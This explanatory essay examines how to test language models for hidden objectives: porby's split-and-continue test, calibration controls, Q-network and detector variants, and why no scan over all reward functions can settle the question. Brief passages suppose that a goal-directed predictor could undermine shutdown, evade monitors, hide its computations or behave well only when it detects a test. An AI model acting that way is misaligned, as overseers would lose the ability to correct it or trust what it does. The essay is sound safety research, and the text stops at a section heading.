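# Searching for hidden objectives in trained predictors: which utility functions can be tested, and which are plausible

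## What it would mean for a predictor to have a hidden objective

A predictor is a machine learning model trained to output a probability distribution over what comes next. The best-known predictors are language models, which take the start of a text and assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could follow. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the tokens that come next in real texts. The model is scored only on its predictions, but it may also learn to pursue another objective, and it may distort its probabilities to advance that objective.

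In July 2023 a researcher who writes as porby published *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, which proposes a test for such hidden objectives. The proposal began as an entry in a contest on corrigibility, meaning that people can correct an AI system or shut it down. The test is to pick one candidate goal, have the model continue real texts, and check whether its continuations serve that goal better or worse than the real ones did. Interpreting the result requires knowing what a predictor without a hidden objective would output, which depends on how training scores predictions.

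### How log loss scores a prediction

Language models are trained to minimize log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave the actual next word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6 nats, and at zero it is infinite. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), on forecasting tournaments, compares an infinite loss to a gambler betting all their money on the wrong outcome and being out of the game.

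Suppose that a certain word really does follow a certain context 70% of the time. On average, different reports about that word cost the following:

| Probability the model reports | Expected log loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.617 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

The honest report does best, and it would do so for any other true frequency. If q is the true distribution and p is the model's, then

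expected log loss = −Σ q(y) ln p(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model's expected loss can be lower. KL(q‖p), the KL divergence, is the excess loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the search for such rules to Brier, who in 1950 wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not game. It also covers the case that matters for language models, where a model sees some context and minimises its expected loss by reporting the true distribution given that context. This guarantee assumes that predictions do not affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld,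 Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that it generally fails when they do.

The table also shows that small distortions increase the loss only slightly. Overstating the probability by five points adds 0.006 nats, while overstating it by twenty points adds about 24 times as much. Training therefore provides only a weak signal for correcting a slight bias.

Real models come close to the minimum without reaching it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training should remove the crudest distortions. Their argument considers all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability for these texts is higher or lower than their share of real data, multiplying their probabilities by some common factor lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The same calculation works for other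 sets of texts, such as the chess games that White wins. If a model gave these games too much probability overall, scaling them down would be an easy way to lower the loss, provided that the model's architecture can represent the correction. Finer errors can survive. Even a model that has learned nothing about language, and gives every possible string the same probability, passes the check that Kalai and colleagues use.

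### What it means to attribute a utility function

A utility function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome. For example, it could give 1 to every chess game White wins and 0 to every other game. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where training reinforces whatever earns a high score, usually say "reward function", and the two terms are interchangeable here.

We say that a system has a particular utility function if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it pursues high values of that function. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number. In its simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best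 cheese-seeking model predicts its moves better than assuming that both directions are equally likely, by 0.19 nats per move. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the improvement is 0.69 nats, the most that a choice between two options allows. The measure is zero for any outcome that the system cannot influence.

Attributions of this kind can be too easy to make. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else fits any behaviour perfectly without explaining it. An attribution is informative only when the function is much simpler than a list of what the system does.

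The choice of baseline is a further difficulty with predictors. MacDermott and colleagues compare behaviour with random choice. A model that continues chess games picks much better moves than chance would, so by their measure it would count as trying to win, even though it may only be predicting the moves of people who were trying to win.

### Purposes in the text and purposes in the model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or told to win. The larger one makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and scores 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting each draw as half a win. Its moves look purposeful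 because the people in the training data were trying to win.

One of Karvonen's experiments bears on whether the model itself is trying to win. Karvonen started games from boards produced by 20 random moves, counting both sides. A system that pursued victory would play as well as it could from there, but the model's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Unfamiliar positions might explain some of that drop. However, Karvonen had also found an estimate of the players' skill in the model's internal activations, and this estimate was "low" in 99.4% of the randomised games. When Karvonen shifted the activations towards high skill, the win rate rose to 43.2%, so the model could play considerably better than it had. Karvonen tentatively suggests that the model treated the random moves as evidence of weak players and predicted more weak moves, as a predictor should. The result counts against winning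 as a hidden objective in this model, but doesn't rule out other objectives.

porby has names for the two possibilities. A trajectory is a whole sequence of outputs, such as a game written out move by move, and behaviour is instrumental when it serves as a means to something further. Trajectory-level instrumental behaviour is goal-seeking by a character or agent in the predicted text, which the model reproduces because it is likely. Model-level instrumental behaviour is a tilt in the model's own outputs that serves a goal beyond the current prediction.

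Suppose that in a certain chess position, human players of a certain strength find White's best move 60% of the time and blunder the other 40%. A faithful predictor gives the two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model with a hidden objective that favours White might give 0.7 and 0.3, and when Black is to move it would give too much probability to Black's blunders. Any single game from either model would look like an ordinary human game. But the second model has about 0.023 nats of excess loss on White's move, and over thousands of its games White wins more often than in the human records that start from the same positions.

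The players' wish to win shaped the records and shapes a faithful predictor's output to the same degree, so its effect cancels when the model is compared with those records. The partisan model's preference affects only the model's output, so it remains as a systematic bias.

The goals that worry porby mostly concern later text. A model might choose an early word because of what that word makes possible twenty sentences later. Even then, as porby points out in an *FAQ* from October 2023, a model that writes one token at a time can act only through its output distribution. Such a goal has to bias some prediction, unless the model can choose among several equally accurate outputs.

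But a model can depart from the ground truth without having any goal. During training, a language model predicts each token from real text. When it generates freely, it reads its own output, and small errors build on one another. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier finding of this drift, in which the entropy of generated text starts out in line with the model's log loss on real text and then rises as the text gets longer. Errors are evidence of a hidden objective only if, across many contexts, they lean towards outcomes that one utility function ranks highly, or consistently away from them.

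### The ideal predictor and goal agnosticism

porby calls a model without any such lean an ideal predictor. Its outputs do not deviate systematically from well-calibrated probabilities, and where several outputs are equally accurate it does not favour the one that would serve some goal. One can still describe it with a utility function, but a peculiar one. In *One path to coherence*, porby defines that function over the model's own outputs given its inputs, and over nothing else. The ideal predictor can write a story in which someone gains a fortune or one in which someone loses it, and neither outcome has any value in its utility function.

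The ideal predictor also doesn't *want* to predict well, in porby's sense of the word, because it takes no steps towards anything. A system that wanted accurate predictions might try to secure more of them, for instance by steering a text towards passages that are easy to predict. In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby describes the ideal predictor's values as satisfied the moment it produces an output. At the other extreme, a system whose training rewards only some distant result has to learn many intermediate actions that earn no reward themselves.

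One reader of that post objected that "reward" and "utility" properly apply to outcomes in the world, and that using them for a model's outputs invites confusion. porby answered that a system's behaviour is also part of the world, so a utility function can cover it. That is formally right, but it brings back the problem that utility functions are too easy to attribute, because one defined over input-output pairs can fit any system. porby accepts this in the *FAQ*, and so defines goal agnosticism, the property that matters, mainly by what it excludes.

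A goal-agnostic system meets two conditions. It can't be accurately described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. A language model may write as a swindler or a nurse depending on the prompt, but a preference breaks goal agnosticism only if it persists whatever the prompt. To show why the second condition is needed, porby imagines a machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it seeks the worst outcomes it can find. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, but it is still dangerous because someone could flip the switch.

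Much of porby's plan for using powerful predictors safely depends on goal agnosticism. The ideal predictor's utility function has no term for a shutdown button, so the model has no incentive to protect the button or press it. The model also has no incentive to disguise its internal computations, so tools for reading them have a chance of working. Simple automatic monitors could watch its outputs without the model trying to evade them. A predictor with a goal of its own could undermine each of these safeguards, to a degree that depends on the goal and how strongly the model pursued it. Goal agnosticism does not protect against misuse, since an ideal predictor will continue a dangerous text if someone supplies the opening.

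porby expected tests on existing models to find nothing, and even had a title ready for the write-up: "An unsurprising failure to elicit model-level instrumental behavior". A null result in a small model says little about larger ones. A positive result in a model trained purely on prediction would be alarming, and porby thought the tests worth running for that reason.

### Assistants and the choice of goals to test

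The AI assistants that most people use are predictors that have been trained further, usually with reinforcement learning among other methods. Log loss on real text is then no longer the only target, so the argument that honest probabilities score best doesn't cover all of training. The effect shows in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards.

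Further training does not always push in that direction. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in several models trained to reason at length. One model, trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, had a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.146 for its base model. Another, trained with reinforcement learning alone, had a gap of 0.156, 0.042 wider than its base model's.

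Poor calibration is not evidence of a goal, as porby notes about GPT-4. But these shifts mean that finding no hidden objective in a base model does not rule one out in the assistant built on it. If a test on the assistant does suggest one, prediction training may not be the cause. porby also suspects that further training may build the values of a "helpful assistant" character into the model, so that they no longer depend on the prompt. That would be a step towards the unconditional preferences that goal agnosticism excludes.

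With either kind of model, a tester has to decide which goals to look for. porby knows of no hard limit on which utility functions a model could learn, and concedes that checking all of them is intractable. Instead, porby proposes starting with the more likely ones. porby's leading candidate is making the model's future predictions more accurate, a goal close to the training task.

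## Testing for one objective at a time

Once a tester has chosen a candidate goal, the test itself is simple. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* gives it as a short piece of pseudocode with these steps:

1. Express the candidate as a reward function, which takes a whole text and returns a number.
2. Take a real text, cut it in half and give the model the first half.
3. Draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities and add it to the text. Repeat until the text is as long as the original.
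4. Score the real text and the partly generated one with the reward function.
5. Do the same for every text in the test set and compare the two totals.
6. Start again with the next candidate.

Both versions of a text share their first half, so any difference between the totals comes from the second halves. A higher total for the model could mean that the model pursues the candidate objective, and a lower total could mean that the model works against that objective. porby sets no threshold for a suspicious difference. The pseudocode passes the totals to an unwritten function called "CheckForSpooky", and porby suggests comparing the difference with the size of the real total and with the differences that other reward functions produce.

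porby had meant to run some of these tests before the contest deadline but fell ill, and the post reports no results. porby's later experiments took a different route. *Soft prompts for evaluation*, a post from February 2024, uses soft prompts, which are input vectors that an optimiser adjusts directly instead of choosing real words. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, the paper that accompanies the post, demonstrates the method on natural language, chess and pathfinding.

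porby thinks that this work partly replaces the earlier tests. Since a hidden goal has to bias some predictions, a model with one predicts worse than it could. If an optimiser can find a soft prompt that improves the model's predictions, it has exposed some of the shortfall. porby tried this on the chat version of TinyLlama, a small language model. A soft prompt of 64 vectors lowered its loss on a broad collection of text from 2.334 to 2.294, and 16 vectors did almost as well. There is an innocent explanation, which is that chat training had taught the model to write as an assistant. The method can reveal missing accuracy, but not whether the missing accuracy serves a goal.

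*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* comes closer to a real run of the procedure, although its subject is the quality of generated text. Its experiments gave language models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a computer program and let them continue. The experiments then compared how uncertain each model was while writing its own continuation with how well it predicted the real one, using 5,000 examples in each setting. This amounts to a split-and-continue test with predictable text as the only candidate objective.

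### A worked example

Suppose that the candidate gives 1 to a story with a favourable ending and 0 to any other story. A tester runs the procedure on 20,000 stories. The real ones average 0.62 and the model's versions average 0.65. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck from one set of stories to another, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 20,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.005.

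The gap of 0.03 is therefore about six standard errors. The formula treats the two sets of endings as independent, but each pair shares an opening, so the true standard error is probably a little smaller. Testing 100 candidates would produce about five gaps larger than two standard errors by chance, but a gap of six standard errors would remain significant after any reasonable correction for that.

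So the model's distribution over endings almost certainly differs from the real one. But the difference can be very cheap in terms of log loss. The smallest excess loss that could produce it is the KL divergence between a 62% chance and a 65% chance:

0.62 ln(0.62/0.65) + 0.38 ln(0.38/0.35) ≈ 0.002 nats.

That is the extra loss for the whole second half of a story. It averages four millionths of a nat per token over 500 tokens, and a model can be that inaccurate without having a goal.

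### Errors that build up

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, worked out how far small errors can shift the average of a reward function. If the reward always lies between −B and B, the model's average and the real average can differ by at most

B √(2 KL),

where KL is the model's excess loss over the whole text. An excess of 0.001 nats per token over 500 tokens gives a KL of 0.5. With B equal to 1, the limit on the gap is then also 1, which is no limit at all for a reward that runs from 0 to 1. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model's total uncertainty about its own text, and there the worst-case gap grows faster than the length of the text.

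These are worst cases, but for at least one quantity, errors don't cancel out in practice. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted real text about as well as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words at each step. When it wrote its own text, the figure rose to 61.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found that models still became more uncertain as they wrote, even at sizes up to about 70 billion parameters. Its proposed explanation is that a model sometimes writes a rare token that it hardly saw in training, then continues poorly from that unfamiliar context. Ordinary language always has more rare words and topics, so more data helps only slowly. At the rate typical of the paper's results for prose, cutting the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data, though results for code improved faster.

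Braverman and colleagues also prove that a simple adjustment can remove any such gap. It multiplies the probability of each text by exp(αf), where f is the text's reward and α is a single number, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The value of α that minimises log loss also makes the model's average reward equal to the real average. This lowers the loss by at least the square of the gap divided by 2σ², where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the reward. In the example, the loss falls by at least 0.03² / (2 × 0.25), or 0.0018 nats per story.

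This result holds for every reward function, so a gap on any of them is a prediction error that the right correction would remove. A model that favours happy endings could have the same gap, and need the same correction, as a model that has merely learned the wrong frequency for them.

### Sampling temperature

porby's procedure draws tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model reports. In everyday use, people often lower the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens before one is drawn. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and near 0 the model almost always writes its top choice.

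Suppose chess players of a certain strength find the best move 60% of the time and spread the other 40% over several bad moves. At a temperature of 1, an accurate predictor of their moves also finds the best move 60% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move every time, as if the players had chosen each move by majority vote.

The effect can be large. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000. At a temperature near 0, it played at a rating of about 1500. They also prove that if all the players faced the same positions, a model that imitated them perfectly could not outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its average reward would equal the average over the players.

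Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, saw the same effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and whose errors differed. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top choice, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' at a temperature of 1. A split-and-continue test on such a model at low temperature would show a large tilt towards truth that came entirely from the sampling.

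Imitation can also lower scores. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the strongest of the Maia chess models, which learn to predict human moves, was trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 and plays worse than those players in all but the fastest games. The paper also reports that the weakest Maia models seem to beat the players they imitate when run at low temperature. Testers can avoid these inflated scores by sampling at a temperature of 1, with no other filtering of unlikely tokens. This does not help when a model scores below the real games because it is a weaker player than the people in them.

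### When miscalibration looks like a preference

False alarms are especially likely when testing for porby's leading candidate, the accuracy of the model's own future predictions. The obvious reward function is the model's negative log loss, which is calculated from the predictions of the same model being tested.

Suppose a model predicts independent tosses of a fair coin, and its only error is to give heads a probability of 0.6. If it generates tosses itself, heads come up 60% of the time and its expected loss is 0.673 nats, compared with 0.714 on real tosses. With 20,000 tosses of each kind, the gap would be about twenty standard errors, which would wrongly suggest that the model was making the coin easier to predict.

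One control is to have a second model score both sets of tosses. The table shows what would happen if the second model used the coin's true probability. All losses are in nats.

| True chance of heads | Model's probability | Model's loss, real tosses | Model's loss, own tosses | Judge's loss, real tosses | Judge's loss, model's tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.714 | 0.673 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
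| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.611 | 0.696 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.526 |

For the fair coin, the judge removes the false alarm. In the second row the coin is biased and the model underestimates the bias, so its own tosses look harder to predict than real ones. In the third row the model overestimates the bias, so its tosses are easier to predict even for a perfect judge, because they are more uniform. A separate judge therefore corrects the error that comes from scoring a model's tosses with its own probabilities, but it doesn't correct every kind of overconfidence. The judge also has to make different mistakes from the first model, because a judge that put the fair coin at 0.6 as well would reproduce the original gap.

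Language models show errors in both directions. The base models in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* resemble the second row, since they are more uncertain about their own text than their loss on real text would suggest. Lowering the temperature pushed them the other way, as did instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up too certain. A careless tester could conclude that base models avoid predictable text and that assistants seek it. The errors in base models could also hide a real but slight preference for predictable text, by making their text less predictable.

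Other controls apply to any candidate:

- The test texts should come from the same mixture of sources as the training data, or the gap may only reflect a difference between the two collections. They should not be texts that the model has memorised, since it would then reproduce the real endings.
- If software decides which endings are favourable, people should check a sample without knowing which endings are real, in case the software treats machine-written prose differently.
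- The tester should also run reward functions that nobody expects a model to pursue, such as one that favours stories with an even number of sentences. If these produce gaps as large as the candidate's, the candidate's gap is probably ordinary error.

The last control follows from porby's advice to compare each difference with the differences for other reward functions. It works best when the control functions are about as hard to predict as the candidate. A story's ending is harder to predict than its punctuation, so even a model with no hidden objective will usually make larger errors on endings.

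Finding no gap is also weaker evidence than it may seem. With 20,000 stories, it rules out an average tilt of more than about one percentage point, for one candidate and one kind of text. If a model raised the chance of a favourable ending by 30 percentage points in only one story out of a hundred, the average would move by 0.3 points, which is less than one standard error. Detecting that reliably would take nearly half a million stories. porby also assumes that the model is not already strongly adversarial, because a model that could recognise the test might behave well during it.

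### Many continuations from one point

To find rare tilts, porby suggests testing particular places in a text where the risk is high or a researcher suspects one. The tester has the model write many continuations from the same point and records how often each next token leads to a high reward. This gives a score for how strongly the model's choice at that point favours the candidate objective.

The chess model in the earlier example favours White by giving White's best move a probability of 0.7, where human players find it 60% of the time and otherwise blunder. If White wins 80% of the model's continuations after the best move and 50% after the blunder, White's overall chance of winning is 0.71 with the model's probabilities and 0.68 with the human ones. The tilt at this single move therefore raises White's chance by three percentage points.

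This test requires knowing how often people chose each move in exactly that position. Without those frequencies, the model's continuations would show only that it tends to pick winning moves, as the players also did. But such records are scarce. Zhang and colleagues found that most positions after about move 16 occur only once in their data. To get real move frequencies, they sampled a million games from each of three datasets and found about 3,000 positions in each with enough recorded moves. In ordinary prose, long opening passages almost never recur.

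A negative result applies only to the tested point in that text. A search through thousands of points will find some that look suspicious by chance, so if the tester picked a point because it already looked suspicious, a positive result there needs a second check with fresh continuations.

### Scoring probabilities with a Q-network

Drawing one token at a time throws away most of what the model reports, which is a probability for every token. porby's next variant uses the whole distribution. It borrows the Q-network from reinforcement learning, a model that estimates how much reward will eventually follow if a given token comes next. The tester trains one for the candidate and checks whether the model's errors lean towards tokens that the network rates highly. If p is the model's distribution, q is the true one and Q(y) is the estimate for token y, a natural measure of the lean is

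Σ [p(y) − q(y)] Q(y).

If the network has learned the win rates in the chess example, the measure gives 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03. This is the same answer as before, and it requires no new continuations.

porby notes that the true distribution is not always available. Averaging over many contexts gets around part of this problem. In each context the tester can subtract the Q value of the token that really came next from the average Q value under the model's probabilities. A single result is mostly noise, but for an accurate predictor the average is zero, even if the Q-network is a poor one. The model also reads real text at every step, so its errors have no chance to build up.

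Zhang and colleagues made a similar measurement for a different purpose. For each move that their model played at a temperature near 0, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1. They scored all of them with Stockfish's evaluation network, which estimates the chance of winning. Low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, mostly through large gains in a few positions. The experiment shows that a learned estimate of reward can detect a small tilt, and that a change in sampling can cause the tilt without any change in the model.

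A negative result is only as reliable as the Q-network. If the network doesn't capture how a word in one sentence affects what happens twenty sentences later, it will give the alternative words the same value, and the test won't detect a tilt between them. The method can also miss a tilt that appears only when the model is continuing its own writing. Each candidate reward function needs its own network, so the method can't check them all.

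### Using the base model as ground truth

When a developer has fine-tuned a predictor, the tester can use the original base model in place of the true distribution. The base model gives probabilities for any context, however rare, and can generate as many continuations as the tester wants. The tester compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, using either their average rewards or a Q-network.

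This comparison assumes that the base model had no hidden objective of its own, because a tilt shared by both models cancels out. A negative result therefore means that the further training added no detectable tilt towards the candidate objective, but the base model may already have had that tilt.

A positive result is hard to interpret because developers fine-tune models to change what they write. An assistant that gives more polite answers than its base model, for example, is doing what its developer intended. Instruction tuning also tends to concentrate probability on fewer outputs, much as a lower temperature does, so it may raise scores on any reward that a majority vote would improve. A tester could lower the base model's temperature until its outputs are about as varied as the fine-tuned model's and repeat the comparison. Any remaining gap would need another explanation.

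### A detector for any goal

All these tests require the tester to name a candidate objective first. porby's last variant would train a neural network to recognise goals from a model's output distributions. The training examples would come from goal-conditioned predictors, whose input specifies what the text should achieve. The tester supplies that goal, so each example can be labelled with it.

A detector trained to name the goal would recognise only goals like those in its examples. porby therefore suggests training the network to report only whether any goal is biasing the predictions. That would be enough for porby's purposes, since a predictor with any such goal is no longer goal-agnostic. porby expects this task to be easier and suggests training on many different goals, but does not build a detector in the post.

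The hardest part may be choosing examples of models without a goal. If these were all nearly perfect predictors, the detector could learn to flag any inaccuracy, so they would need to include models that drift, models run at low temperature and models that are badly calibrated. The detector would also need some access to the ground truth to tell a hidden objective from the purposes of the people in the data.

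Researchers also disagree about what the labels should mean. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts researchers who attribute goals when this helps predict behaviour with others who look for distinct states inside the model. The two approaches could lead to different labels for the same example, and a detector would learn whichever definition its makers had used.

The developers of a trained detector could estimate how well it generalises by leaving whole families of goals out of training and testing it on those. If it caught 90% of the unfamiliar goals, a negative result on a new model would be some evidence that the model had no hidden goal, provided that any real hidden goal resembled the artificial ones. If it caught only the kinds of goal it was trained on, a negative result would be no stronger evidence than testing for each of those goals separately.

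## Why every reward function cannot be tested

Scanning every possible reward function would probably not be enough to find a hidden objective, even with unlimited computing power. The scan would flag every imperfect model, and the reward functions it found would not show whether the model had a goal. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby concedes that nobody could run such a scan, but writes that it would suffice.

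### The number of candidates

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, or about 10⁴⁷. The simplest kind of reward function assigns each text either 1 or 0. Each text can have either value, so the number of these functions is 2 to the power of 10⁴⁷.

A long list of candidates is less of a problem than it sounds, because the tester can reuse one set of texts for all of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how many texts are enough. If a reward always lies between 0 and 1, its average over n independent texts misses the true average by t or more with a probability of at most

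2 exp(−2nt²).

Suppose the tester wants to know the gap between the model's average reward and the real one to within 0.01. Knowing each average to within 0.005 is enough. With K candidates there are 2K averages, so the chance that at least one of them is further off than that is at most 4K exp(−2n × 0.005²). Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(80K) / 0.00005.

| Candidates | Texts needed from each source |
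|---|---|
| 1 | 88,000 |
| 1,000 | 226,000 |
| 1 million | 364,000 |
| 1 trillion | 640,000 |
| Every yes-or-no labelling of ten-token texts | about 10⁵¹ |

These figures are conservative, since 20,000 stories gave roughly the same precision for a single candidate in the earlier example about favourable endings. More importantly, going from one candidate to a million multiplies the required sample by only about four, because n depends on the logarithm of K. However, the tester has to fix the list of candidates before looking at the texts.

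The work of scoring the texts, however, grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A million candidates and 364,000 texts from each of the two sources make about 730 billion scores. At a microsecond each, one processor would need about eight days. Scoring would take far longer if a language model had to read the text for each score.

For somewhat longer lists of reward functions, scoring the texts becomes impossible long before sampling them does. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of code. By the formula, 14 million texts from each source would be enough to test every reward function these programs can express, but no computer could run that many programs.

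For the full set of labellings, even the sampling is infeasible. There are 2ᴺ labellings of N possible texts, and the logarithm of 2ᴺ is N ln 2, so the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of texts. Most ten-token texts are gibberish, but the sample is still too large without them. At GPT-2's figure of 24 equally likely words per step, there are roughly 24¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹³, plausible texts of ten tokens, and the formula gives a sample size of about 10¹⁸. For texts of 500 tokens, the number of plausible texts is around 10⁶⁹⁰.

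With a smaller sample, a perfect predictor would fail too. If the sample has 100,000 real stories and 100,000 generated ones, all different, then one possible reward function assigns 1 to each generated story and 0 to everything else. The generated stories average 1 on this reward and the real ones average 0, however good the model is.

### Every imperfect model fails some test

Suppose now that sampling is free and the tester knows both distributions exactly. If p is the model's distribution and q is the true one, the gap in average reward is

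Σ [p(y) − q(y)] r(y).

Among rewards between 0 and 1, the one that makes this largest pays 1 wherever the model's probability is too high and 0 wherever it is too low. The gap is then the sum of all the excess probability. Since p and q each add up to 1, the excesses and the shortfalls are equal, so the largest gap is also

½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

This quantity is the total variation distance between p and q, which is zero only when the two are identical. A search over all rewards therefore flags every imperfect model, and the largest gap it finds measures only the model's inaccuracy. Low excess loss keeps the distance small, but not zero.

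Over long texts, the distance can be large even when each prediction is nearly right. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.51 on every toss of a fair coin. For a single toss, the largest gap between the model and the real coin is 0.01. For a sequence of 10,000 tosses, suppose the reward is 1 if more than 50.5% are heads and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 for about 84% of the model's sequences and about 16% of real ones. A tester who saw only this gap of 0.68 might conclude that the model was strongly biased toward heads.

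porby's advice to compare each gap with the gaps for other rewards does not help here. Every labelling has a mirror image that exchanges yes and no, and the mirror image has the same gap with the opposite sign. Over the full set, each objective that the model seems to pursue comes with another that it seems to oppose equally strongly.

### The reward implied by an error

It is even possible to write down a reward function that accounts for a model's errors exactly. Imagine a model that values some reward r but also pays a price, β per nat, for departing from the truth. It would choose p to maximise

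Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖q).

The best choice multiplies each true probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Working backwards from the model's probabilities gives the reward:

r(y) = β ln [p(y)/q(y)].

Adding a constant to r doesn't change the model's choice. We can check the formula for r by substituting it into the expression above. For any distribution p′ that the model might have chosen, the total is −β KL(p′‖p), which is highest when p′ equals p.

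Take a case with three possible outcomes, and set β to 1:

| Outcome | Truth | Model | Implied reward | Reward with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.223 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

The implied reward averages 0.026 under the model and −0.025 under the truth. The difference is KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), which is positive for any imperfect model. This model could equally be described as liking B and disliking A or as overestimating B and underestimating A. The implied reward is the list of the model's errors in a different notation, and it exists whenever the same outcomes are possible under the model and the truth.

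A tester can estimate this reward without knowing the true distribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains an identity that researchers use to infer rewards from demonstrations. When a classifier is trained on equal numbers of examples from two sources, the best possible classifier's log-odds for an example equal the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources. If the sources are a model's writing and real text, those log-odds are the implied reward with β equal to 1. For outcome B, the classifier would give a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, probability that the model produced it, and the log-odds would be ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. Searching over all reward functions therefore amounts to building a detector of machine-written text, which can work well even on a model that has no goal.

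Developers already score responses with a version of the formula that uses an earlier copy of the model in place of the truth. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies two properties of these scores that matter for inferring a goal from them.

An outcome can have a high implied reward and still be unlikely. The researchers trained a small language model on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training, the implied reward ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of new cases, but the model could not write a single valid route. The implied reward depends on the ratio of an outcome's probability after training to its probability before, so an outcome that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a high score and still almost never happens.

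The scores also depend heavily on exact wording. Razin and colleagues show that when training raises the implied reward of one response, it may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A goal such as "stories should end well" would cover both wordings, but an implied reward can also reflect errors specific to one of them. It can therefore fit a model's probabilities perfectly without corresponding to any aim a person would recognise.

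### Any behaviour maximises something

The trivial utility function that rewards whatever a system does appeared in work on AI agents long before today's language models. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considers agents that maximise a utility function over their whole history of actions and observations. Dewey uses the trivial function to prove that these agents share no characteristic behaviour, since any agent maximises its own version of the function by acting as it already does.

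AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that values exactly those twitches. The example is part of a dispute about whether theorems on rational choice show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that they don't, because every possible behaviour satisfies them. Some critics reply that training usually scores systems on results, and so removes preferences like one for twitching. That may well be true, but it is a claim about training that doesn't follow from the theorems.

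Predictors choose at random among tokens, so they need a slightly different construction. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that one reward always fits such behaviour: the logarithm of the probability that the system gives to each action. This is the implied reward again, with uniformly random choice in place of the truth. Under this reward, the value of any later situation is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities there, which is ln 1, or zero, so the system has no reason to plan ahead. Any predictor, even one that did plan twenty sentences ahead, can therefore be described as completely myopic.

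### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

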